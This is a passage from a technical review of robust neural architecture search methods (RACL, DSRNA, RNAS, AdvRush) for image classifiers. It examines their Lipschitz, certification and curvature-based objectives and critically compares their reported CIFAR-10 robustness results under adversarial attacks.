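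These constants refer to Euclidean ($\ell_2$) length, but the attacks in the experiments have an $\ell_\infty$ budget. A perturbation that shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 (0.031) has a Euclidean length of 1.74, so the bound should use $\varepsilon = 1.74$. The constant for max pooling is also too low in this norm. With overlapping 3×3 windows at stride 1, brightening one pixel can brighten nine outputs, which triples the length of the change.

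A sum can't change by more than its parts do together. The constant of an edge is therefore at most

$$\lambda^{(i,j)} = \sum_o \alpha_o^{(i,j)} \lambda_o .$$

An edge that gives weight 0.2 to the identity, 0.3 to average pooling at stride 1 and 0.5 to a convolution of norm 3 has a constant of $0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2.0$. Changing the weights to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, respectively, lowers the constant to 1.4.

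The same argument applies at a node. If $\Delta_i$ is the size of the change at node $i$, then

$$\Delta_j \leq \sum_{i<j} \beta^{(i,j)} \lambda^{(i,j)} \Delta_i .$$

Dong and colleagues turn this into one factor per node, multiply the factors within each cell, and multiply the results over all $N$ cells:

$$\lambda_F \leq C \prod_{k=1}^{N} \prod_{j} \sum_{i<j} \beta^{(i,j)} \sum_o \alpha_o^{(i,j)} \lambda_o ,$$

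where $C$ covers the final classifier and the loss function.

RACL searches with eight cells of four intermediate nodes each, which makes 32 factors. If every edge is like the one in the example and the $\beta$ values at each node sum to 1, moving from the first set of weights to the second lowers the product from $2.0^{32}$, about 4.3 billion, to $1.4^{32}$, about 47,000. This modest shift towards the identity reduces the bound about 90,000-fold, but it would not be expected to make the network 90,000 times harder to attack. Even the lower figure guarantees nothing, since random guessing among ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of only 2.3, so the bound is at best a guide to the direction in which the search should move.

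### Where the product over nodes fails

Expanding the inequality for $\Delta_j$ gives a sum over all paths from the cell's inputs to node $j$, with the edge constants multiplied along each path. The product over nodes is a shortcut that works for a single node as long as every factor is at least 1, because no node can then change by more than the product of the factors up to that point.

With factors below 1, the shortcut fails for nodes in parallel. If two nodes each read only the cell's input and pass on half of it, each changes by 0.5 times as much as the input, but the product of their factors is 0.25. If one node has "zero" on all its edges, its factor of 0 makes the whole product 0, even though the perturbation still passes through the other nodes.

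The formula also omits the effect of concatenating the four intermediate nodes at the cell's output. If all four change equally, the Euclidean length of the output's change is twice that of each node's change. Over eight cells, this omission could make the formula underestimate growth by a factor of 256, which is small compared with how much it overestimates growth in other ways.

The ranking of cells is probably less reliable than the bound itself. If their factors are equal, four nodes in a chain and four nodes side by side get the same product, so the bound can't be used to tell a deep cell from a shallow one. The bound also applies to the blended supernet with its search weights, not to the retrained network.

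### Architecture parameters with a margin for uncertainty

An architecture parameter in ordinary DARTS is a single number. RACL instead draws each $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from a log-normal distribution (the logarithm of the value is normally distributed) and learns the distribution's mean and spread. Log-normal values are always positive. A product of independent log-normal variables is also log-normal, and a weighted sum of them is approximately log-normal. The bound consists of sums and products, so it is approximately log-normal too.

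Dong and colleagues approximate the sum on an edge by a log-normal distribution with the same mean $M$ and variance $V$. Under this approximation, the sum's logarithm has variance $\sigma^2 = \ln(1 + V/M^2)$ and mean $\mu = \ln M - \sigma^2/2$. They repeat this at each node. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the variance $\sigma^2$ for the whole network is the sum of the 32 logarithms' variances, and the mean $\mu$ is the sum of their means plus $\ln C$.

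Adding the variances assumes that the factors vary independently. If all six normal cells share the same sampled parameters, as they do in DARTS, their factors rise and fall together. The sum of six identical terms has 36 times the variance of one term, but the formula would give only six times, understating the uncertainty.

The search then requires the bound to stay below a target $\lambda^*$ with probability at least $\eta$:

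$$\Pr\big[\bar\lambda_F \leq \lambda^*\big] \geq \eta \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \ln \lambda^* - \mu \geq \Phi^{-1}(\eta)\, \sigma ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $\eta = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(\eta)$ is 1.28, so the mean has to lie 1.28 standard deviations below the target. An operation with an uncertain weight widens $\sigma$, and the search must make up for it with a lower mean.

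To make the constraint convex, Dong and colleagues replace $\sigma$ with $\sigma^2$, which changes the confidence level. For example, if $C = 1$ and each of the 32 logarithms has mean $\ln 1.4$ and variance 0.01, then $\mu = 10.77$, $\sigma^2 = 0.32$ and $\sigma = 0.57$. The original constraint requires a target of at least 98,000. The altered one allows a target as low as 71,000, but the bound stays below 71,000 with a probability of only 77%.

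The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) handles the constraint. Write the violation as $c = \mu + \Phi^{-1}(\eta)\sigma^2 - \ln\lambda^*$. The search minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \theta\, c + \frac{\rho}{2}\, c^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\theta$ is an adjustable price on violations and $\rho$ is a fixed number. It takes a gradient step on the means, then one on the standard deviations, and then adds $\rho c$ to $\theta$. The price rises for as long as the bound is too high. As written, the squared term also penalizes a bound below the target, so the method treats an upper limit more like a value to hit.

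### RACL's results

Dong and colleagues searched on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, then retrained the chosen cells with seven-step PGD. They used the same training for cells from searches that had optimized only for clean accuracy. These figures are from the 2020 version of the work; the journal version appeared in 2025.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
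| AmoebaNet | 3.2 | 83.41% | 45.59% | 39.47% |
| NASNet | 3.8 | 83.66% | 51.72% | 48.02% |
| DARTS | 3.3 | 83.75% | 49.53% | 44.91% |
| PC-DARTS | 3.6 | 83.94% | 47.36% | 41.92% |
| RACL | 3.6 | 83.89% | 53.29% | 49.34% |

RACL builds on PC-DARTS and beats it by 7.4 points under PGD-20, with the same number of parameters and almost the same clean accuracy. It beats NASNet by only 1.3 points, although NASNet's search did not target robustness.

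Of the RobNet models, Dong and colleagues compare RACL only with RobNet-small and RobNet-medium, which they chose for their similar size. RACL leads RobNet-medium by 0.2 points and has 5.6 points more clean accuracy. They leave out RobNet-free, although it is slightly smaller than RobNet-medium and its published accuracy under PGD-20 is 3.4 points higher than RACL's.

Dong and colleagues' comparison with other defences lists RACL at 53.3% and TRADES, a different way of training against attacks, at 51.0%. The 53.3% matches RACL's PGD-10 result. Its PGD-20 result is four points lower, which would put it behind TRADES. That is a large drop for ten extra steps, since RobNet-free lost 0.06 points between 10 and 20 steps. The likely reason is that the two attacks used different step sizes. The 20-step attack used steps of 2/255, but the ten-step attack used steps of a tenth of the budget, at least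 in the tests without adversarial training. Ten steps of that size can barely cover the distance from the clean image to the edge of the budget.

The ablation, also under PGD-10, casts some doubt on the theory.

| Search setting | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bound, no distributions | 84.09% | 48.12% |
| $\eta = 0.9$, $\rho = 0.0001$ | 85.24% | 45.54% |
| $\eta = 0.9$, $\rho = 0.01$ | 78.71% | 51.23% |
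| $\eta = 0.7$, $\rho = 0.001$ | 82.15% | 51.17% |
| $\eta = 0.9$, $\rho = 0.001$ (final) | 83.89% | 53.29% |

Limiting the Lipschitz bound without the distributions gained only 0.8 points over PC-DARTS. The other 5.2 points came with the log-normal sampling, and every variant except the final one scored below NASNet. Each row is a different cell from a different search, so some of the spread may be due to chance in which cell each search found. Repeating the searches, or training a set of random cells the same way, could have shown how much.

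Without adversarial training, RACL's accuracy under PGD-10 was 1.93%. No other network in the comparison exceeded 0.42%, but 1.93% is still far too low to be useful.

### DSRNA: two measures in the search objective

Hosseini, Yang and Xie (2021), in *DSRNA*, a differentiable search of robust architectures, put the measure of robustness straight into the objective. Their search adjusts the architecture parameters $\alpha$ to minimize

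$$\sum_i \Big[ \mathcal{L}\big(w^*(\alpha), \alpha, x_i\big) - \gamma\, R\big(w^*(\alpha), \alpha, x_i\big) \Big]$$

on validation images, where $R$ is the robustness measure and $\gamma = 0.01$ sets its weight. As in DARTS, the weights $w$ minimize the ordinary training loss, so the search needs no attacks.

The first choice of $R$ is a certified lower bound, a distance within which no attack can change the prediction. The method encloses the output of each building block between two linear functions of its input. A ReLU, for example, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If its input $z$ lies between −1 and 3, its output lies between $0.75z$ and $0.75(z+1)$. An architecture parameter in front of a block multiplies both limits. Feeding the limits of one block into the next yields limits on the class scores. A distance is certified if, for all images within it,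 the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

Hosseini and colleagues include batch normalization in these limits, but RACL's constants leave it out. The omission matters because doubling all the weights of a convolution doubles its spectral norm but doesn't change the output after batch normalization.

The second choice of $R$ takes less computation. It uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each pixel. For a small perturbation $\epsilon$ whose values are at most $\delta$, output $k$ changes by approximately

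$$|J_k(x) \cdot \epsilon| \leq \delta\, \|J_k(x)\|_1 ,$$

where $\|J_k\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute derivatives. If an output has derivatives of 0.5, −2 and 1 with respect to three pixels, the sum is 3.5, and shifting each pixel by at most 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.35. $R$ is minus the average of this limit over outputs and images. It describes the network near actual images, which is where attacks happen, but it assumes that the derivatives stay the same across the whole budget.

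On CIFAR-10, the certified version scored 59.24% under AutoAttack, the Jacobian version 59.11%, and a combination of the two 59.83%, while RobNet-free scored 50.13%. This nine-point lead doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because Hosseini and colleagues trained their networks with Jacobian regularization, a penalty on large derivatives, while the RobNets had adversarial training. The attacks may also differ. The FGSM test used a budget of 2/255, but the 58.38% listed for RobNet-free probably comes from a test at 8/255, since it is only 5.6 points above the network's accuracy under PGD-20 at that budget.

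PC-DARTS-ADV is a fairer baseline because it was trained the same way as DSRNA. Its search perturbs the architecture parameters, not the images. It scored 55.29% under AutoAttack, about four points below either version of DSRNA. After transfer to ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, the certified version of DSRNA scored 2.3 points higher than PC-DARTS-ADV under AutoAttack but 1.2 points lower under PGD-100. All these figures are averages of five runs.

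The certified distances are much smaller than the perturbations used in attacks. The average certified distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.0049, or about 1.2 of the 256 colour levels, compared with 0.0024 for RobNet-large. Attackers are usually allowed eight levels, so the guarantee covers less than a sixth of that range, although Hosseini and colleagues write that maximizing these measures guarantees robust architectures.

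### Restraining feature distortion

*Robust Network Architecture Search via Feature Distortion Restraining* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that measures how much perturbations from real attacks grow. The researchers first compared the feature maps of clean and adversarial images in two hand-designed networks. The difference grew by orders of magnitude from the first layers to the last, and it was much smaller in adversarially trained networks.

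They quantify the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two distributions:

$$D_{KL}(P, Q) = \sum_s P_s \ln \frac{P_s}{Q_s} .$$

If a channel's activity divides equally between two positions on a clean image and 60 to 40 on the adversarial version, the divergence is 0.02. With a split of 51 to 49, it is 0.0002. Averaging over the channels of each cell's output and then over all cells gives the network's vulnerability $\mathcal{F}(\alpha)$. RobNet's FSP distance had served a similar purpose as a filter on finished candidates. Qian and colleagues made theirs a constraint on the search, which they called RNAS:

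$$\min_\alpha\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} + \mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}_{\text{val}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{F}(\alpha) \leq H ,$$

with weights that minimize the adversarial training loss.

The search trains only the weights for the first 15 epochs. In the first half of each later epoch, it alternates between updating the weights and the architecture parameters on adversarial examples, without enforcing the limit. In the second half, it moves the architecture parameters to the nearest point at which the vulnerability is at most $H$. The search produces RNAS-H with $H = 10^{-4}$ and RNAS-L with the stricter limit $H = 10^{-5}$.

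Qian and colleagues also gave other networks the same 600 epochs of seven-step PGD training as their own, which avoids the main flaw in DSRNA's comparison with RobNet. The table includes results under C&W, an attack by Carlini and Wagner that uses a different loss from ordinary PGD.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.63% | 48.81% | 42.48% | 43.43% |
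| DenseNet-121 | 84.85% | 48.31% | 35.68% | 44.18% |
| RACL | 83.62% | 50.02% | 44.13% | 47.64% |
| RobNet-free | 83.98% | 51.68% | 46.07% | 48.06% |
| DSRNA | 80.98% | 51.34% | 38.92% | 48.85% |
| RNAS-H | 84.13% | 53.48% | 50.74% | 50.54% |
| RNAS-L | 85.16% | 54.85% | 45.57% | 52.34% |

DSRNA's lead over RobNet-free under AutoAttack shrinks from nine points to 0.8, and its clean accuracy is three points lower. RACL falls slightly behind RobNet-free on every measure but still leads ResNet-18 by 4.2 points under AutoAttack. Mok and colleagues also retrained RACL for their own comparison in *AdvRush*.

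The C&W column is hard to reconcile with the AutoAttack column. Qian and colleagues describe all the attacks as limited to the same kind of budget, yet C&W reduced RNAS-L's accuracy by about seven percentage points more than AutoAttack did, and DSRNA's by ten points more. Either C&W exceeded the budget or AutoAttack missed many successful perturbations. If the C&W figures are right, RNAS-L is no more robust than RobNet-free, but RNAS-H keeps its lead.

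The hand-designed baseline in the table is again weak. Ning and colleagues' better-trained ResNet-18 reached 51.5% under PGD-100. In the table's experiment, RNAS-L reached 53.70% under that attack and RACL reached 49.86%. Compared with the better-trained ResNet-18, RNAS-L leads by only about two points and RACL is behind.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose steadily as the limit $H$ shrank, which suggests that the constraint contributes. When Qian and colleagues trained the same cells on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, robust accuracy first rose and then fell sharply as $H$ shrank. RNAS-L leads RNAS-H by 1.8 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but trails it by 0.9 on CIFAR-100, 1.4 on SVHN and 1.2 on Tiny-ImageNet. Qian and colleagues attribute this to a cell that overfits the search dataset.

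### Small bounds and dense cells

Under RACL's bound, "zero" is better than the identity, and the identity is better than any convolution with a norm above 1. In the RobNet experiments, however, denser cells and cells with more convolutions were more robust. The RobNet search space, where operations are added without weights, illustrates the conflict. If all 28 operations in a cell are turned on and every convolution has a norm of 3, each edge contributes $3 + 1 = 4$. The four nodes receive two, three, four and five edges, so their factors are 8, 12, 16 and 20, and the product is 30,720. Without the convolutions the product is 120, and for an empty cell it is 0, the best possible value by this measure.

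The loss term partly resolves the conflict. Convolutions raise $\lambda_F$, but a network without them can't learn to classify images well, and a small constant is of little use if the clean loss is high. RACL balances the loss against the constant. Its final cell has as many parameters as the PC-DARTS cell, so the limit evidently didn't remove the convolutions. Setting $\rho = 0.01$ strengthened the limit, and both clean and robust accuracy fell.

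Adversarial training probably explains more of the difference between the bound and Guo and colleagues' ranking. The bound is calculated from the convolutions as they are during the search, whereas Guo and colleagues ranked cells after adversarial training had made the convolutions less sensitive to perturbations. A cell with more convolutions has more capacity to learn this lower sensitivity, which the bound doesn't take into account.

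RACL's results don't show whether density helps, because its finished cells, like those of DARTS, all have eight connections. RNAS hints that it may, since Qian and colleagues describe both of its cells as densely connected, in line with RobNet. Their constraint depends on how much real attacks distort the features of adversarially trained weights, so an extra convolution can lower the measured distortion even though it would raise a worst-case bound.

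*Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures (2022)* argues that a search should minimize the adversarial loss itself, since that is the goal, rather than any indirect measure. RNAS already does so in part. Minimizing this loss requires an attack on every batch during the search, which the Lipschitz bound and both DSRNA measures avoid.

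## AdvRush: searching for a smooth loss around the input, 2021

AdvRush, which Mok and colleagues published in 2021, is another differentiable search that runs without attacks. Unlike RACL and DSRNA, it limits curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the image changes. Mok and colleagues also trained and attacked RobNet-free, RACL and several other networks under identical settings, so their paper compares these searches more fairly than the original papers do.

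### How curvature helps an attacker

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss is approximately

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and $H$ is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a CIFAR-10 image, $H$ has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction in which the image can change, and the matching eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, belongs to the direction in which the loss curves upwards most sharply.

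With a single pixel, $g$ and $H$ are ordinary numbers. Suppose the gradient is 0.2 and the attacker can move the pixel by 0.1. The gradient adds $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$ to the loss. A curvature of 1 adds another $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 0.1^2 = 0.005$, for a total of 0.025. A curvature of 10 would instead add 0.05, for a total of 0.07. The two losses have the same value and slope at the original image, but the attacker can increase the second almost three times as much.

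In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) used the same relation to ask how far an attacker has to move the input to raise the loss by a given amount. To raise the loss in the example by 0.5, the pixel has to move by 0.82 when the curvature is 1 but only by 0.30 when it is 10. Assuming that the quadratic approximation holds, they derived upper and lower bounds on the smallest successful perturbation, both of which shrink as $\lambda_{\max}$ grows.

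They also found that fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on adversarial examples greatly reduced the curvature of its loss. To test whether low curvature causes robustness, they fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-18 with a penalty on curvature instead of adversarial training. Its accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Lower curvature therefore seems to account for much, but not all, of the benefit of adversarial training.

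A nearly linear loss is hard to attack only if its slope is also small, and AdvRush has no direct penalty on the slope. With a gradient of 2 and no curvature, the same step of 0.1 adds 0.2 to the loss, more than in either case above. Searching for a smooth loss is therefore compatible with the view of Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear.

### The theorem and its assumptions

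Mok and colleagues draw theoretical support from *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020). That paper considers two networks with the same architecture but different weights, such as one trained normally and one trained adversarially. A curve through the space of weights can join the two while keeping the clean loss low along the whole curve. Zhao and colleagues attacked nine models along such curves with PGD and found that the adversarial loss rose and fell with $\lambda_{\max}$.

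Their theorem explains this correlation under three assumptions:

- the clean loss is the same everywhere on the curve;
- the quadratic approximation is accurate within the perturbation budget;
- the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature.

A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ along the gradient then raises the loss to about

$$L(x) + \varepsilon \|g\| + \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2} \lambda_{\max} .$$

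If the first two terms are the same for all models on the curve, only the third can differ, so the adversarial loss rises linearly with $\lambda_{\max}$.

The proof derives equal gradient norms from the equal clean losses, but this step doesn't work because two models can have the same loss on an image and very different gradient norms there. If their losses also agreed on all nearby images, the gradients would match, but so would the curvatures, leaving no difference to explain. The theorem therefore needs equal gradient norms as a separate assumption.

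The third assumption is less accurate after ordinary training, which AdvRush uses during its search, than after adversarial fine-tuning. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature, where 1 means perfect alignment. It averaged 0.43 after ordinary training and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning. With a cosine of $c$, the top eigenvector contributes $c^2 \lambda_{\max}$ to the curvature along the gradient, which is about 18% of $\lambda_{\max}$ for ordinary training and 81% for adversarial fine-tuning.

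A more serious gap is that the theorem compares different weights in one architecture, while a search compares different architectures. Two architectures can differ in clean loss and slope as well as curvature. Mok and colleagues also assume that an architecture with low curvature after ordinary training will be more robust after adversarial training, which doesn't follow from the theorem.

Later evidence suggests that curvature may be too coarse a measure for a robust architecture search, which has to rank networks that will all get adversarial training. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), robust training reduced normalized curvature by more than three orders of magnitude, but the more robust of the two robustly trained models compared had slightly higher curvature.

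### The search, step by step

AdvRush uses the DARTS supernet and its eight candidate operations. Ideally, the penalty would be the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, $\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$, which is small only if every eigenvalue is small. But the Hessian has about 9.4 million entries for each image, so computing it at every step is infeasible.

Two gradients are enough to measure the curvature in a single direction $z$:

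$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x)}{h} .$$

Averaging the squared length of $Hz$ over many random directions would give the square of the Frobenius norm, but each direction requires another gradient computation. Mok and colleagues instead follow Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in using one direction, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1. This is the direction of the FGSM attack, and the loss tends to curve sharply along it. Calling it $z^*$, the penalty is

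$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = \big\| \nabla_x L(x + hz^*) - \nabla_x L(x) \big\| .$$

In the one-pixel example, a step of 0.1 raises the gradient from 0.2 to 0.3 if the curvature is 1, so the penalty is 0.1. If the curvature is 10, the gradient rises to 1.2 and the penalty is 1.0.

The step size $h$ must be fairly large because networks with ReLU activations are piecewise linear. Within each piece, the second derivatives of the class scores are exactly zero, so a tiny step would miss the changes of slope between pieces. Mok and colleagues set $h = 1.5$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this moves each of the 3,072 values by $1.5/\sqrt{3072} = 0.027$, or about 7/255. The penalty then measures how much the gradient changes over nearly the whole range available to an attacker with a budget of 8/255.

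The search proceeds as follows:

1. For 50 epochs, run DARTS as usual.
2. For ten more epochs, keep training the weights on the ordinary loss, but update the architecture parameters to minimize $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} + \gamma \mathcal{L}_\lambda$, with $\gamma = 0.01$.
3. Derive the final cells and retrain the network as in DARTS.

The warm-up is necessary because the loss surface of a randomly initialized supernet has no useful information about the candidates. The penalty acts only on the architecture parameters, so the search can reduce curvature only by changing how much weight each operation gets. In the last ten epochs, $\mathcal{L}_\lambda$ fell more steeply than in an ordinary DARTS run, so the supernet became smoother.

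That doesn't guarantee a smoother final network, which has new weights and only some of the supernet's operations. Mok and colleagues plotted the loss around an image for the retrained AdvRush and P-DARTS networks, and the AdvRush surfaces look flatter after both ordinary and adversarial training. But the plots show only two-dimensional slices of a 3,072-dimensional space, and the paper doesn't report eigenvalues for the final networks.

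### Seven networks with the same training

Mok and colleagues trained all the networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with seven-step PGD and a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 84.09% | 45.86% | 43.22% |
| DARTS | 3.3 | 85.17% | 50.45% | 46.79% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 | 85.95% | 50.49% | 47.46% |
| RACL | 3.6 | 84.63% | 50.62% | 47.64% |
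| P-DARTS | 3.4 | 85.37% | 51.32% | 48.52% |
| RobNet-free | 5.6 | 85.00% | 52.09% | 48.56% |
| AdvRush | 4.2 | 87.30% | 53.07% | 50.05% |

AdvRush has the highest accuracy in every column. Under AutoAttack, it beats RobNet-free by 1.5 percentage points, and its clean accuracy is 2.3 points higher, with three quarters as many parameters. The "3.04% improvement" that Mok and colleagues report is the 1.5-point gap as a share of RobNet-free's accuracy. They give one figure per network and no spread between training runs. Judging by the spread Ning and colleagues saw between runs of their own networks, the lead is probably real but not large.

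The P-DARTS result most weakens the case for searching for robustness. P-DARTS is a version of DARTS that deepens the supernet during the search to make it more like the final network. Although its search optimized only clean accuracy, it matched RobNet-free under AutoAttack with far fewer parameters and beat RACL by 0.9 points. Of the three robust searches in the table, only AdvRush clearly beat it.

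AdvRush also beats ResNet-18 by 7.3 points under PGD-100, but its 52.80% is only 1.3 points above Ning and colleagues' better-trained ResNet-18.

Mok and colleagues also built adversarial examples against each network and tested them on the others. AdvRush correctly classified between 65.4% and 68.5% of these transferred examples, depending on which network they were built against, and in nearly every case it did better than any other network. Much of this advantage may come from its higher clean accuracy. AdvRush correctly classified 66.89% of the examples built against DARTS, and DARTS correctly classified 64.78% of those built against AdvRush. This difference of 2.1 points is the same as the difference in their clean accuracy.

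The other headline result is that AdvRush reached 55.91% accuracy under FGSM after ordinary training, without adversarial examples. This is weak evidence of robustness, since Mok and colleagues note that PGD brings the accuracy of such networks close to zero. In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' tests at a budget of 4/255, an ordinary ResNet-18 had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but 0.2% under PGD-20. After adversarial fine-tuning, its accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD-20. When the loss is strongly curved, the gradient at the original image is a poor guide for a long step, so FGSM often fails. A high FGSM score can therefore be a sign of high curvature.

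### Results on other datasets

The cell found on CIFAR-10 also did well when Mok and colleagues trained it on other datasets, though they left RobNet-free and RACL out of these comparisons. On CIFAR-100, AdvRush had 30.15% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 28.67% for DenseNet-121 and 25.83% for P-DARTS, but DenseNet-121's clean accuracy was 3.6 points higher. On Tiny-ImageNet, AdvRush was only 0.8 points more accurate than P-DARTS, at 23.58% compared with 22.74%.

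The SVHN results are suspiciously high. AdvRush had 91.14% accuracy under PGD-20, only 5.4 points below its clean accuracy, and P-DARTS had 89.58%, whereas RobNet-free had reached 55.59% on this dataset in Guo and colleagues' tests. It seems likely that PGD missed some adversarial examples. Mok and colleagues instead suggest that a robust architecture may be enough on easier datasets, even without advanced training methods. They ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps, but extra steps don't help when the gradients are uninformative, and they report no AutoAttack results for SVHN.

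### A different weight decay, a different ranking

Weight decay shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at each update. In a supplement, Mok and colleagues repeated the adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a weight decay of 0.0005 instead of 0.0001 and left the other settings alone. The accuracies under PGD-20 were:

| Network | Weight decay 0.0001 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvRush | 53.07% | 54.61% |
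| RobNet-free | 52.09% | 50.38% |
| P-DARTS | 51.32% | 50.07% |
| RACL | 50.62% | 52.75% |
| DenseNet-121 | 50.49% | 51.15% |
| DARTS | 50.45% | 53.14% |
| ResNet-18 | 45.86% | 47.06% |

With the higher weight decay, AdvRush stayed first, but DARTS moved from sixth place to second and RobNet-free fell from second to fifth. Mok and colleagues write that all the networks gained some accuracy, but RobNet-free actually lost 1.7 points and P-DARTS lost 1.3. DARTS with the higher weight decay did slightly better than AdvRush with the lower one.

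RACL trails RobNet-free by 1.5 points under one training setting and leads it by 2.4 under the other, and neither setting is obviously the right one. Training every network the same way is therefore not enough to establish which architecture is more robust. A fairer test would tune the training separately for each architecture. AdvRush ranks first under both settings, which is better evidence than either table alone, but DARTS is surprisingly strong, so it is unclear how much the curvature penalty contributes.

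### How much the penalty adds

Running the same search without the curvature penalty, which amounts to running DARTS for 60 epochs, tests the penalty's effect directly. With the original weight decay, the resulting network had 84.01% clean accuracy and 52.03% accuracy under PGD-20, about one point below AdvRush's 53.07%. AdvRush leads the DARTS network in the main comparison by 2.6 points, so the search without the penalty accounts for about 1.6 of those points.

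Changing the strength of the penalty also had little effect on robustness. As $\gamma$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1, accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 52.70% to 53.67%. Accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 50.04% with the chosen value of 0.01 and was between 49.11% and 49.62% with the four other values. With any of those four, AdvRush would have led RobNet-free by about half a point to one point.

The networks from all five searches with a penalty were more accurate under PGD-20 than the network from the single search without one, which suggests that the penalty helps a little. Clean accuracy improved less consistently. It rose by 3.3 points at $\gamma = 0.01$, but was lower than the unpenalized network's at the two strongest penalties. Very strong penalties also made the validation loss explode during the search.

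A single search without the penalty is a weak baseline because DARTS itself is erratic. According to *Stabilizing Differentiable Architecture Search via Perturbation-based Regularization* (2020), validation error is very unstable after DARTS turns its blend of operations into a discrete cell. A one-point difference could come from the particular cell a run produces, and only repeated runs of both searches could show how often the penalty helps. AdvRush can also fail badly in other search spaces. In the one that Wu and colleagues trained exhaustively, it found a network with 33.0% accuracy under PGD, while random search averaged about 47%.

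### Adversarial losses made the cells worse

Instead of penalizing curvature, Mok and colleagues also tried attacking the supernet and choosing the operations that did best under attack. They used FGSM and seven-step PGD, and updated the architecture parameters on the adversarial loss either from the beginning or only in the last ten of 60 epochs. All six resulting networks were less robust than the network found by plain DARTS.

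The table compares them with the networks from the five AdvRush searches. Each design has 16 operations, eight in the normal cell and eight in the reduction cell. The parameter-free operations are pooling and the identity.

| Search | Parameters (millions) | Parameter-free | Separable convolutions | Dilated convolutions | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRush, $\gamma = 0.001$ | 4.2 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 52.70% |
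| AdvRush, $\gamma = 0.005$ | 4.2 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 52.93% |
| AdvRush, $\gamma = 0.01$ | 4.2 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 53.07% |
| AdvRush, $\gamma = 0.02$ | 3.8 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 53.42% |
| AdvRush, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 3.7 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 53.67% |
| FGSM, 50 epochs | 2.9 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 48.76% |
| FGSM, 60 epochs | 3.0 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 48.41% |
| FGSM, last 10 of 60 | 2.3 | 12 | 1 | 3 | 46.48% |
| PGD, 50 epochs | 2.3 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 46.37% |
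| PGD, 60 epochs | 2.1 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 46.22% |
| PGD, last 10 of 60 | 2.3 | 12 | 1 | 3 | 46.81% |

Mok and colleagues suspect a conflict between the two levels of the search. The search trains the weights on clean images and the architecture parameters on perturbed ones, so each update may undo part of the other. If so, training both on perturbed images should help. They report trying this in the supplement, but the network reached only 46.87% under PGD-20, so the mismatch can't be the whole problem.

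A rival explanation is that adversarial losses led the search to smaller networks with hardly any separable convolutions. The six networks have 2.1 to 3.0 million parameters, compared with 3.7 to 4.2 million for the AdvRush networks. Across these 11 networks and P-DARTS, the correlation between parameter count and accuracy under PGD-20 is 0.96, calculated from the published figures. But most of this correlation comes from the gap between the two groups, and within the AdvRush group the two smallest networks are the most robust.

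Parameter count alone probably doesn't explain a gap of four to seven points, since RobNet-large gained only one point under PGD-100 from nearly five times as many parameters. The type of operation may matter more. DARTS applies each separable convolution twice in a row, but applies each dilated convolution, which spreads its filter over a wider area, only once. Replacing a separable convolution with a dilated one therefore halves both the layers and the parameters on that edge. Mok and colleagues didn't widen the six networks to match AdvRush in size, which would have helped separate these effects.

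The two searches that switched to an adversarial loss after 50 ordinary epochs hint at how this happens. Both ended up with 12 parameter-free operations out of 16, far more than any other search. At the time of the switch, the convolutions had learned only from clean images and were easy to attack. Pooling and the identity don't amplify perturbations as such convolutions do, so shifting weight towards them was probably the quickest way to lower the adversarial loss. This would help the supernet at that stage but leave the final network with too few convolutions to benefit from adversarial training.

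This doesn't rule out adversarial losses in general. Later searches also use them, including RNAS and the one in *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures*.

### What the robust cells contain

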